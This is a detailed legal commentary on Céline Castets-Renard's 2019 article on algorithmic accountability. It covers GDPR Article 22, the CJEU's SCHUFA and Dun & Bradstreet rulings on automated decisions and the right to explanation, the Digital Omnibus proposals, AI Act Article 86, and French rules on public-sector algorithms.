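# Céline Castets-Renard on accountability for automated decisions under the GDPR

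## The 2019 article and how Article 22 of the GDPR works

Céline Castets-Renard is a French legal scholar who writes about regulating algorithms and artificial intelligence. She is a full professor in the civil law section of the University of Ottawa's law faculty, where she holds a Tier 1 Canada Research Chair in the international and comparative law of AI. In 2019 she also held a chair at ANITI, an AI institute in Toulouse, and was an adjunct professor at Fordham University in New York.

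In 2019 a Fordham law journal published Castets-Renard's *Accountability of Algorithms in the GDPR and Beyond*, a 47-page article on how European law treats automated decisions about people. She had presented it at a Fordham workshop in April 2018, the month before the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, began to apply. Her thesis is that the European rules are "too weak and too diverse" to protect people. They are weak, she argues, because the exceptions are wide and the safeguards attached to them are of little use to the people affected. They are diverse because the GDPR, although it applies directly in every Member State, lets each state write its own exceptions.

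Castets-Renard objects that people affected by an automated decision cannot find out how it was made, and that the law does too little to help them. She grants that algorithms are usually more accurate than people, and that credit scoring is at least trained on real payment records rather than someone's earlier opinion of the borrower.

Much of her legal argument concerns Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated individual decisions. The data subject is the person whom the data concern, and the controller is the body that decides why and how to process them. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as creditworthiness, health or performance at work. Profiling does not always lead to a decision, and automated decisions do not always involve profiling. For example, a system can fine the owner of every car that a speed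 camera catches without evaluating the owner's character or habits. Recital 71 is also relevant. A recital is an introductory paragraph of an EU law that guides interpretation but is not binding by itself. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection authorities that the European Data Protection Board has since replaced, issued guidelines on automated decisions in February 2018. These are not binding either, but they show how the authorities interpret the law.

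### The three conditions

Article 22 gives the data subject a right not to be subject to certain decisions. The right applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it produces legal effects for the person or affects him or her in a similarly significant way.

Suppose a woman applies for a loan on her bank's website. The bank's software fetches her score from a credit agency, compares it with a threshold and shows her a refusal a few seconds later. No employee has seen the application. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of what Article 22 covers, so her case is among the clearest. Castets-Renard directs her criticism at two small changes to the facts that would make the case harder.

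If the bank adds a clerk who confirms each refusal with a click, the decision is arguably no longer "solely" automated, in which case none of Article 22's limits and guarantees apply. Castets-Renard thinks this makes Article 22 far too easy to avoid, because a controller can pretend that something other than the machine played a part, and outsiders have little means of checking. She adds that even honest reviewers find it very difficult to depart from a machine's suggestion and to justify doing so afterwards.

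Under the Working Party's guidelines, which Castets-Renard quotes at length, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and it must be carried out by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

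Deference is harder to deal with. A loan officer who has full authority, opens every file and then nearly always follows the score would probably pass the Working Party's test, at least on paper. A data protection authority that suspected deference would have to go into the bank and compare the officer's decisions with the machine's. The guidelines therefore answer her objection in principle, but much of it remains because deference is hard to prove.

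The other change concerns the effect on the applicant. A refused loan is significant, but it is less clear whether a slightly lower credit limit would be, or being steered towards a more expensive product. Castets-Renard objects that nobody can say where "significantly" begins, and that the word seems to require a high level of impact. A decision may fall short of that level and still do harm or discriminate. The objection is fair, because Recital 71's two examples, online credit and online recruitment without human intervention, are both well above any plausible threshold and so don't show where it lies.

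### SCHUFA: when a credit score is itself a decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, gave a judgment that bears on all three conditions. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen*, is better known as *SCHUFA*, after the private German agency at its centre, which sells banks and other businesses information on people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay by grouping that person with others who have similar characteristics, on the assumption that members of the group will behave alike.

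A woman whom the Court calls OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against the company. OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be a "decision" under Article 22.

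The Court held that a credit score can itself be a decision. The GDPR does not define "decision", but Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as acts with legal effects, and Recital 71 says a decision "may include a measure". The Court therefore read the term broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. It briefly found that the "solely" requirement was met, because scoring is profiling and the score is produced by an automated process. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. Where a lender "draws strongly" on the score in this way, the agency that produces it has taken an automated decision.

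The CJEU was worried about circumvention. If the score were mere preparation and only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would have decided nothing and so would not owe the applicant any information about the logic of the score. The bank might owe the applicant that information but generally would not have it.

After the ruling, the woman with the loan application no longer has to show that nobody at the bank exercised judgment. She can turn to the agency and argue that the bank relies heavily on its scores. Castets-Renard treated a loan officer's deference to the machine as a way to avoid Article 22, but that deference is now a reason to apply it.

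The ruling's reach is limited because the Court tied its reasoning to situations with three parties, in which one company scores the applicant and another acts on the score. If a bank computes scores itself and has an employee sign the refusals, a lawyer could argue by analogy with the ruling, but it would be more direct to apply the Working Party's test of meaningful involvement. "Draws strongly" is also a matter of degree, so a lender that weighs the score against income, savings and a conversation with the applicant may well fall outside Article 22. The ruling does little to clarify "significantly", because a score that settles almost every application was never a borderline case.

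### A right to invoke or a prohibition

Article 22 is worded as a "right not to be subject" to such decisions when its conditions are met, and Castets-Renard reads this wording literally. She contrasts it with the EU's 2016 directive on data processing by police and criminal justice authorities, which requires Member States to prohibit comparable decisions. She writes that a ban that governs the controller is quite different from a right that belongs to the data subject. She rates French law above the GDPR because the French legislature chose a ban.

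If Article 22 only confers a right to object, the bank may automate all its loan refusals and deal with objections as they come. Castets-Renard observes that a person has to know about an automated decision before she can exercise the right, so an applicant who does not know that a machine turned her down will not object. If Article 22 is a prohibition, the bank needs a valid exception before it uses the system, and a data protection authority can step in even if no customer has ever objected.

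Castets-Renard reports that the Working Party read Article 22 as a general prohibition, and the Court of Justice has now settled the matter the same way. In SCHUFA it held that the provision "lays down a prohibition in principle", and that an infringement does not depend on anyone invoking it. The Court's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), a press release on the judgment, repeats the point in plainer words. Her reading of the text was therefore wrong, or at least not adopted, though the result is the stronger protection she was asking for.

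### The three exceptions

A controller may still make a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the data subject, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the data subject has given explicit consent. Castets-Renard calls these exceptions broad, but thinks the European starting point protects people better than the American one, under which a company may use algorithms to make decisions unless a rule forbids it.

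The bank would probably rely first on the contract exception. The Working Party accepted that human involvement can be impractical when a controller handles very large quantities of data, but it required the controller to show that automation is necessary, taking into account whether a method less intrusive for privacy would do. If the bank's branches already employ loan officers who assess the same product, the bank would find it difficult to argue that automation is necessary.

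Authorisation by law covers, for instance, the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion. It is an opening clause, meaning that each Member State can add to it, and the resulting differences between national laws are a large part of what Castets-Renard means by "too diverse". Under the SCHUFA judgment, national law must contain suitable safeguards and cannot authorise profiling that breaches the GDPR's general principles or its ordinary conditions for lawful processing. The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law offered a valid exception. The Wiesbaden judges already had serious doubts, because the German provision regulates the use of scores but not their creation.

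Explicit consent is the exception that troubles Castets-Renard most. It was not in the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced. The GDPR defines consent as freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. She objects that, in practice, companies routinely prompt people to agree to all sorts of processing, and that people get so much information that their agreement means little. Our applicant, for example, will tick a consent box to get the loan. Castets-Renard also doubts that anyone can explain an algorithmic process to a layperson well enough for consent to be real.

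The law is stricter on paper than this picture suggests. Consent is hard to describe as freely given when a bank requires it from anyone who applies. Castets-Renard asks whether a controller must allow people to revoke consent, and Article 7 of the GDPR lets them withdraw it at any time. Her point about practice still holds, because the definition of consent helps an applicant only if someone enforces it. The consequences also extend beyond ordinary loans, since explicit consent can also permit automated decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. Without that consent, Article 22 allows such decisions only for reasons of substantial public interest with a basis in law. It requires further safeguards in both cases.

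SCHUFA did not outlaw credit scoring. A week after the judgment, Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, pointed out that a score might fit one of the exceptions, but the agency would then have to meet the additional duties for automated decisions.

### The safeguards, and what contesting achieves

When a controller relies on contract or consent, it must at least allow the data subject to obtain human intervention, express his or her point of view, and contest the decision. The refused applicant can write to the bank, ask for a person to look at her file, explain that the agency has recorded a debt she paid years ago, and dispute the refusal.

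According to Castets-Renard, nobody knows what happens after a person contests an automated decision. The right to contest a decision "is not a right to reconsider it", she writes. An applicant who rejects the automated decision might end up with no decision at all. If the applicant does get another, Article 22 doesn't require a human to make it, so the same software could refuse them again. A right to demand that a human re-examine the decision would have protected people better.

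This seems too pessimistic if one reads the three safeguards together. The guidelines require a reviewer who has the authority and capability to change the decision and who thoroughly assesses all the relevant data, including anything the data subject has added. That comes close to the manual re-examination she wanted. Article 12 of the GDPR also requires the bank to tell the applicant, normally within a month, what it has done about the request. But neither provision guarantees a fresh decision, and a bank could comply by reporting that an employee had looked at the file and agreed with the automated decision.

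Castets-Renard's stronger objection is that even a willing reviewer may be unable to review a decision if the process involved data and algorithms from third parties, models trained elsewhere, or inherently opaque machine learning methods. The facts of SCHUFA support this. The bank's employee sees a number from an agency that treats its factors and weights as trade secrets. He may be able to correct an obvious mistake about a paid debt, but he cannot tell whether the mistake affected the score. The value of the applicant's right to contest the decision depends heavily on whether she can demand an explanation of it, which is disputed.

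Under Recital 71, controllers should also use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, correct inaccuracies, keep the risk of error low and prevent discriminatory effects. Castets-Renard welcomed these measures but regretted that the legislature had put them in a recital, where they would matter only if the Court of Justice chose to use them. The Court did so in SCHUFA, holding that a national law authorising automated decisions must include these measures. Such a law must also provide at least human intervention, the chance to state one's view and the right to challenge the decision, although the wording of Article 22 requires these three safeguards only for decisions based on contract or consent. Her caution about recitals was reasonable in 2019, but the Court has since removed much of the reason for it on this part of Recital 71.

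Castets-Renard doubted that Article 22 would have much practical effect on complex and opaque systems. It may have more effect than she expected, since Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links an €825 million fine against Uber to automated decisions under the article.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would change Article 22, among other provisions. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a package of amendments to the GDPR, the cookie rules, the Data Act and the AI Act, meant to cut businesses' compliance costs.

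The Commission wanted to drop the language of a right. Its version provided that a decision with legal or similarly significant effects may rest solely on automated processing only in the three situations already listed in Article 22. Logically, this is close to what the Court held in SCHUFA, since "allowed only if" and "prohibited unless" exclude the same cases. The more substantive change was to the contract exception, under which a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it just as well. The accompanying recital added that a controller with several equally effective automated solutions should choose the less intrusive one, so the controller would compare automated solutions with each other but no longer with a human decision-maker. A refused loan applicant could no longer argue that the bank's loan officers could have made the decision, and it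 is hard to think of an online loan that would fall outside the exception.

The proposal went to the European Parliament and the Council, where the Member States' governments sit, and both must agree before it becomes law. The Council's first response, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* of 20 February 2026, deleted both the new Article 22 and the recital. EDRi, the European network of digital rights organisations, welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft*, saying the Commission's wording could have made automated decisions easier to justify in contractual contexts. It urged the governments to reject any reopening of the matter.

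They reopened it within three months. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a further draft dated 21 May, again reworded Article 22. It returned to the old form of the provision, a data subject's "right not to be subject" to automated decisions, and kept the three minimum safeguards. But the recital retained the Commission's central point about contracts, that the controller is not prevented from automating a decision just because a human could also take it. Banks and other businesses would notice this part of the reform most. The Council presidency later reported that governments had converged on most of the GDPR provisions.

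On 21 October 2026 the Council announced its negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation. The May wording of Article 22 was a draft for discussion among delegations and can't be taken as the text governments adopted five months later. Parliament had no position as of 25 October, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, and the two institutions cannot begin to negotiate until it has one. In the meantime, banks and credit agencies remain subject to Article 22 as adopted in 2016 and as the Court of Justice interpreted it in SCHUFA.

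## Does the GDPR give a right to an explanation?

A right to explanation would require a controller to tell a person the reasons for a particular automated decision. No binding article of the GDPR mentions such a right. Legal scholars began arguing in 2016 about whether the regulation contains one, and Castets-Renard sided with those who thought it did not. The Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the regulation does contain such a right.

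### The wording

Articles 13 and 14 require a controller to inform the data subject without waiting for a request. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from her, and Article 14 applies when it gets the data from somewhere else. Article 15 gives her a right of access, so the controller must answer when she asks. Under a clause shared by Articles 13(2)(f), 14(2)(g) and 15(1)(h), a controller that takes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers must disclose that it does so and give "meaningful information about the logic involved". It must also set out the significance and the envisaged consequences for the data subject.

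Recital 71 repeats the three safeguards in Article 22(3) and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". No other part of the GDPR mentions an explanation.

"Logic" can mean how a system works in general or why it reached a particular decision. A bank explains its system if it tells every applicant that its software looks at income, time at the current address and unpaid debts, and rejects anyone below a certain score. It could publish this before anyone applies. The bank explains a decision if it tells one applicant that she was rejected because of an unpaid debt on her file. She needs to know about the debt to contest the refusal, and the scholars' disagreement was largely about whether the GDPR entitles her to be told.

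### The scholarly dispute

Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, told computer scientists that the GDPR would "effectively create" the right. They wanted explanations that relate a model's inputs to its predictions well enough to show which features matter most and whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to a minority applicant. They said much less about the law. Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, later noted that the first version of Goodman and Flaxman's paper based the right on Recital 71 and a subsequent version based it on Articles 13 and 14.

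Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They examined each provision that might contain the right. Article 22(3) does not mention an explanation, and a recital can help to interpret a rule but cannot create one, as the Court of Justice had held decades earlier. The omission also looked deliberate. In 2013 the European Parliament had proposed putting the right in the article itself, but the Council preferred the recital, and the final text followed the Council.

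Wachter and colleagues argued that Articles 13 and 14 give no right to an explanation of a particular decision. A controller gives these notices around the time it obtains the data, before there is any decision to explain, so it can only describe the system. Article 15 was harder to rule out, because a person can invoke it after a refusal. They argued that it has the same wording as the notice duties and should mean the same thing, and that "envisaged consequences" refers to the future. They added that most Member States had limited the equivalent right in the 1995 directive to the general workings of a system. They concluded that the GDPR gives only a limited "right to be informed", though they allowed that courts might later develop something more.

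The drafting history is good evidence about Article 22 but weaker evidence about Article 15, which Parliament's amendment did not concern. The point about the future tense doesn't prove much either, because an applicant the bank has already turned down may still want to know how the same score will affect her next application.

Selbst and Powles thought both sides had neglected the most important phrase, "meaningful information". The information has to be meaningful to the data subject, who is presumably not a technician. They proposed judging whether it is meaningful by what she can do with it, such as contest the decision or work out whether she has a discrimination claim. They wanted a flexible standard, and pointed out that the German, French and Dutch versions of the phrase variously suggest usefulness, reliability and intelligibility.

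Selbst and Powles also attacked the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. A trained model generally gives the same output for the same input, so anyone with a full account of the model and the applicant's data can work out her result. This argument has a gap, because neither side thought the GDPR required a full account, and a vague description of the system could still leave her unable to do this. Selbst and Powles answered that such a description would hardly be meaningful. They wrote that a list of features without their weights might help her spot an error, but "is not much of an explanation".

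Kaminski (2019), in *The Right to Explanation, Explained*, also held that the GDPR includes a right to explanation. She complained that the dispute over this right had obscured the larger set of accountability rules around it.

In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), Edwards and Veale were unsure of the legal basis for a right to an explanation and more doubtful that it would help people. Ordinary access requests take so much time and persistence that mainly journalists and insiders use them effectively. Even an applicant who gets an explanation may find nothing to challenge, since designers rarely write bias into a model on purpose and it may only show across all users. Edwards and Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which the right becomes an empty formality, as online consent has. In the earlier *Slave to the Algorithm*, which Castets-Renard cites, they also wrote that the explanations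 computer scientists know how to produce may not be what the law means by information about logic.

### Castets-Renard's argument against an existing right

In her introduction, Castets-Renard denies outright that the GDPR gives a right to an individual explanation. She is more cautious in her detailed argument, where she writes that it seems "too early" to affirm such a right, even an implied one, because nobody knows whether the Court of Justice will read Article 22 broadly in the light of Recital 71.

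Her main reason is that information about a system's logic does not let a person "know and understand what exactly happened to him". Source code would not help a layperson, and a plain-language description would be more useful but still general. Recital 71 is not binding, so nobody can base a claim on it. She accepts that Article 22(3) sets only minimum safeguards, so a court could add an explanation to them, but she does not treat that possibility as an existing right.

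Castets-Renard denies that the GDPR requires an explanation of the decision. On the same page, following the Working Party's guidelines, she writes that the information given to the data subject must be comprehensive enough for them to understand the reasons for the decision. Such information is an explanation in the ordinary sense of the word, and she doesn't reconcile the two statements.

She also expected trade secrets and intellectual property to prevail over access, since the GDPR calls for respect for them but gives no rule for reconciling them with transparency. This was open to doubt even in 2019. Under Recital 63, such interests should not lead a controller to refuse all information, and Castets-Renard herself reports the Working Party's view that secrecy is no excuse for denying access. A recital in the EU's 2016 trade secrets directive also preserves the data subject's right of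 access.

Castets-Renard wrote that the right to an explanation is not the most relevant question about the GDPR's impact. She was more concerned that people could receive all the information the law promises and still be unable to prove that a system was biased.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Some national courts addressed this question before the Court of Justice did. In March 2021 the District Court of Amsterdam required an explanation of the logic behind an automated decision in a case against the ride-hailing company Ola. Mostowy (2022) records that the court relied on Article 15, read in view of Article 22.

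The Austrian case began when a mobile operator refused a customer, whom the Court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good. The agency disclosed nothing more after losing, but Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that it had done enough.

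CK challenged the council's decision, and the Vienna administrative court had to determine what information the agency must give her. The court's expert proposed that the agency disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data are given the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

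The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives the data subject "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making mechanism worked and of its result. It relied mainly on the provision's purpose, since people cannot properly exercise their Article 22(3) rights to state their view of a decision and contest it if they do not understand the reasons for it. The Court also compared the language versions and treated their different senses of "meaningful" as complementary. Its reasoning is close to the argument Selbst and Powles made in 2017.

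The Court used Recital 71 to interpret a binding article, so Castets-Renard was right that a recital cannot be the sole basis for a claim. But she had expected any change to come through Article 22, and it came through the right of access.

Under the judgment, the controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and intelligibly. Because the explanation must cover what was "actually applied", the agency must explain any difference between the profile the operator used and the favourable one CK received. The Court added that handing over an algorithm or another complex formula, or describing every step of the process in detail, does not satisfy the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The formula on the expert's list would therefore not have been sufficient.

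Complexity does not excuse the controller either. Selbst and Powles had already accepted that if a technology cannot provide what the law requires, controllers cannot lawfully use it. In *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, Loredan (2026) turns to Article 25 of the GDPR, which obliges controllers to build data protection into their systems. Loredan finds that earlier studies of the right to explanation had overlooked this article. It is a sensible place to look, because a lender that does not think about explanations until a complaint arrives may discover that its model cannot supply one.

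The Court held that if a controller considers information to be a trade secret or to contain other people's protected personal data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the data subject may see. The Court also held that the GDPR precludes a rule like Austria's, which generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret. Trade secrecy can still justify withholding information in a particular case, but Castets-Renard's prediction that it would generally prevail no longer holds.

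### An explanation by changed inputs

The Court suggested that a controller could, for example, explain a profile by telling the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) had already proposed explanations of this kind, which do not require describing how an algorithm works internally, although it also denied that the GDPR contained a binding right to an explanation.

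In an invented example, a credit agency starts every applicant at 30 points. It adds 1 point for each €100 of monthly income and 2 points for each year at the current address, and it deducts 15 points for each unpaid debt. The bank lends to anyone with at least 50 points. Our loan applicant earns €2,000 a month, has lived at her address for one year and has one unpaid debt. Her score is 30 + 20 + 2 − 15 = 37, so the software refuses her. The agency then recalculates her score, changing one input at a time.

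| Change to her data | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | Refusal |
| No unpaid debt | 52 | Loan |
| Income of €3,300 a month | 50 | Loan |
| Eight years at the address | 51 | Loan |

The agency can tell her the changes and the results without disclosing the points or the formula. She learns that the debt alone was enough to get her application refused. If she paid it years ago, she can have the record corrected and contest the refusal on a specific ground.

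A weakness of this method is that the agency chooses which changes to report. If it had told her only that she would need an income of €3,300, that would have been true, but she would never have noticed the error about the debt. A real model may have hundreds of inputs, which gives the agency far more to choose from. The Court said only that the Vienna court could find this form of explanation sufficient, and the controller must in any case make clear which personal data it used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must be able to understand how the controller used those data. An agency that left out the debt would not have met that standard.

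### Bias against groups and the burden on individuals

The table shows the applicant that a longer stay at her address would have helped, but not whether the address rule excludes recent immigrants who repay as reliably as everyone else. To find that out, she would need the scores and repayment records of many applicants. Castets-Renard objected in 2019 that personal data law gives rights to individuals, while discrimination usually concerns groups. The ruling does not resolve this objection. The Vienna expert wanted other people's scores to check CK's own result, and those scores might have revealed part of a pattern, but the Court left access to third parties' data to case-by-case balancing.

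An explanation is also slow to obtain. CK won in October 2019, and in February 2025 the courts were still settling what the agency had to tell her about a €10 phone contract. This bears out Edwards and Veale's complaint about the burden on individuals and lends some support to Castets-Renard's view that the existence of the right was not the main issue. Her claim that the GDPR contains no right to an individual explanation is no longer tenable after the judgment, but her more cautious statement that it was too early to affirm one was reasonable at the time.

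On 19 March 2026 the Court of Justice ruled that a controller may refuse an access request made solely to seek compensation for an alleged breach of the GDPR, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of 'abusive' request for access*. An applicant who wants to understand and contest the rejection of her application has a different purpose, so the ruling should not stop her from requesting access.

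### The separate right in Article 86 of the AI Act

The right in the GDPR applies only when a decision is solely automated, so a bank whose loan officers exercise real judgment can deny that it owes an explanation under Article 15(1)(h). The EU's 2024 AI Act fills part of this gap.

Article 86 gives the right to a person affected by a decision that a deployer, the organisation using an AI system, bases on the system's output. The system must be listed as high-risk in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems for assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding on public benefits. Article 86 excludes the listed systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role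 in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated or to rest on personal data. The bank therefore cannot avoid it by putting a loan officer in charge. Unlike the French right to an individual explanation, Article 86 binds private companies as well as public bodies. EU or national law may provide for exceptions, and the right applies only to the extent that EU law does not already grant it elsewhere. After *Dun & Bradstreet*, the GDPR already covers solely automated decisions, so Article 86 should matter most where a person decides with a machine's help.

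The GDPR right can also apply where the other right does not. The invented score above is a fixed formula, and it may not count as an AI system if people wrote all its rules by hand. The applicant would then have to rely on the GDPR. For more complex models, both rights face a question that Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* raises, which is whether there is reliable evidence that explanations of AI outputs are suitable for this purpose.

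The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, made Article 86 applicable from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed the main rules on high-risk systems. Because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, a deployer could argue that nobody can use its right to an explanation until those rules apply.

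## French rules on public-sector algorithms and the differences between national laws

France regulated automated decisions four decades before the GDPR applied. Its data protection law of 6 January 1978 gave people a right to know and contest the reasoning behind automated results used against them. According to Castets-Renard, this law inspired the provision on automated decisions in the 1995 EU directive. The right had little effect in France. Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *L’ineffectivité du droit d’accès à l’information sur les algorithmes*, write that it was nearly abandoned around 1990 and that the CNIL, the French data protection authority, played a major part in this.

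France's Digital Republic Act of 7 October 2016 required public bodies to tell people when they base a decision on an algorithm, and to explain the algorithm on request. The data protection law of 20 June 2018 then relied on the GDPR's opening clause to let public bodies make solely automated decisions about individuals under certain conditions. Castets-Renard finds it surprising that the government benefited from this exception, since mistrust of government databases had led to the original data protection law in 1978.

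The 2016 duties are in the *Code des relations entre le public et l'administration*, which Castets-Renard cites as the "Code administratif". The 2018 rules are now in Article 47 of the 1978 law.

### One benefit decision, step by step

Suppose a family benefits office's software cuts a woman's housing benefit from €240 to €150 a month without any employee looking at her case. Article 47 permits this only if the software uses no sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

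Under Article L311-3-1 of the Code, the letter announcing the cut must state explicitly that the office based the decision on an algorithm. Etalab's *Les algorithmes publics*, a French government guide for public bodies, explains that this notice must also give the purpose of the processing and tell her how to ask for more information.

If she asks, Article R311-3-1-2 requires the office to tell her, in intelligible form:

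- how, and how far, the algorithm contributed to the decision
- which data it processed and where they came from
- the parameters and, where relevant, their weights, as applied to her situation
- the operations it carried out

The office might answer that the software set the amount without human involvement, took her income from the tax authority, and reduced her benefit by a fixed share of every euro above a threshold. If the income figure includes wages from a job she has lost, she would know to contest it. Because the decision was solely automated, Article 47 also requires the office to have enough control over the algorithm, and any changes to it, to explain to her in detail how it applied the algorithm in her case. Castets-Renard calls this an explicit right to an individual explanation, which she could not find in the GDPR.

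Article L312-1-3 of the Code requires the office to publish online the rules of the main algorithms it uses for individual decisions, whether or not anyone asks. According to Etalab, this duty applies only to bodies with more than 50 full-time staff and to local authorities with more than 3,500 inhabitants. A village that uses a points system to allocate nursery places therefore doesn't have to publish the rules, but it still has to put the notice on its decisions.

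The woman can also ask the office to reconsider. Article 47 forbids the office from deciding such an appeal by algorithm alone, so a person has to re-examine her file. Castets-Renard wanted the GDPR to guarantee this kind of re-examination, but she does not mention that French law already guaranteed it for administrative decisions.

If the letter contains no notice, the decision is void. This sanction took effect on 1 July 2020 and applies only when the decision is solely automated. If an employee had approved the cut on the software's recommendation, the woman would still have been entitled to the notice and the information, because the Code applies whatever the degree of human involvement. But no statute would make the decision void if the notice were missing.

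Ducros and colleagues trace the political history of this gap. In 2016 the Senate added the notice to the government's bill against the government's wishes, arguing that people would never use a right to information about algorithms if nobody told them one was being used. In 2018 the Senate's law committee saw that public bodies were reluctant to comply and proposed making any decision without the notice void. The government accepted the sanction but moved it to the provision on solely automated decisions. Ducros and colleagues argue that courts could probably already have annulled partly automated decisions under the 2016 text, and that the 2018 change cast doubt on this.

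Private companies have a lighter duty. When a company relies on a contract or on consent for a solely automated decision, it must disclose the rules and main characteristics of the processing on request, except for secrets protected by law. It does not have to explain how those rules produced a particular result. As the National Assembly's rapporteur, Forteza (2018) restored this disclosure condition to the bill in *Amendement n° CL84*.

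### Secret and self-revising algorithms

A group of senators challenged the 2018 law before it was enacted, objecting that public bodies would give up their judgment of individual cases and that nobody could know the rules of a system that teaches itself. The Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews whether French statutes comply with the constitution, upheld the exception for administrative decisions in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018). It reasoned that the algorithm only applies rules and criteria that the controller has set in advance, and it interpreted the exception's conditions strictly.

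One condition is that a public body may not base an individual decision exclusively on an algorithm whose operating principles it cannot disclose without harming certain secrets or interests. Castets-Renard praises this rule for reconciling secrecy with transparency, but she contradicts herself about what it means. In her account of French law, she writes that algorithms protected by secrets or intellectual property "do not have to be excluded", but in her proposals she writes that the French framework does exclude them.

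The decision supports exclusion, but more narrowly than Castets-Renard states it. Exclusion depends on whether the algorithm's operating principles can be disclosed. A public body may keep source code confidential if it can still tell people how the algorithm works, which may be what she meant by the more permissive statement. The exclusion also applies only where the algorithm is the sole basis for the public body's decision.

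Intellectual property is a weaker ground for exclusion than either of her statements suggests. The Conseil constitutionnel referred to a list in Article L311-5 of the Code, which covers government deliberations, defence, foreign policy, public security, the investigation of offences and similar matters. Business secrets appear in a different article. The list ends with other secrets protected by law, so a lawyer could argue that it covers a software supplier's secrets. That argument would not help a benefits office much, because the office would still have to explain the result to the woman in detail.

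The other condition bars a public body from basing a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the controller's control and validation. Castets-Renard takes this to rule out machine learning and deep learning generally, which goes too far. A model does not revise its own rules if an office trains it on old files, tests and approves it, and then leaves it unchanged. The duty to explain is probably the greater obstacle for such a model. Etalab advises that public bodies may use machine learning they cannot explain only as an aid to a human decision-maker.

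### How public bodies and courts apply the duties

In 2023 Ducros and colleagues, a team of law and computer science researchers and students at the university in Créteil, near Paris, tested whether people could use these rights. They chose 14 public and private algorithms, ranging from one in a metro turnstile to one that estimates the risk of tax fraud. For each, they sent a request under the GDPR, the Code, the French rules on access to source code, or some combination of these. They received six replies on the substance, five of which were refusals. The sixth was from Pôle emploi, the public employment service, which sent the source code of a program that ranks jobseekers' emails by priority. The sample was too small and selective to give a national rate of compliance, but some of these bodies had clear duties and did not reply at all.

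The team also collected 163 administrative court rulings from June 2022 to August 2024 that mention Article L311-3-1. Of these, 161 concerned social benefits, and most claimants were contesting demands to repay money. One lawyer, Pierre-Henry Desfarges, represented the claimant in 90% of the cases. He had worked on technology law before he moved to benefits, where he continued to use the argument based on this article. The rulings are therefore better evidence of how courts treat one type of claim than of how often public bodies omit the notice.

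Only one court, the administrative court of Cergy-Pontoise, annulled a decision because the notice was missing, in a December 2022 case about a demand to repay housing benefit. In about 40% of the cases, courts annulled the decision at least partly on grounds unrelated to the rules on algorithms.

The courts usually reasoned that an algorithm had only selected the claimant for a check, and that an inspector had then examined the file and found an overpayment. They concluded that the repayment demand was not based on the algorithm, so the office owed no notice. This reasoning has some merit, because whether the office overpaid someone does not depend on why it checked. But it also means that the office need not tell people that it checked them because of a risk score.

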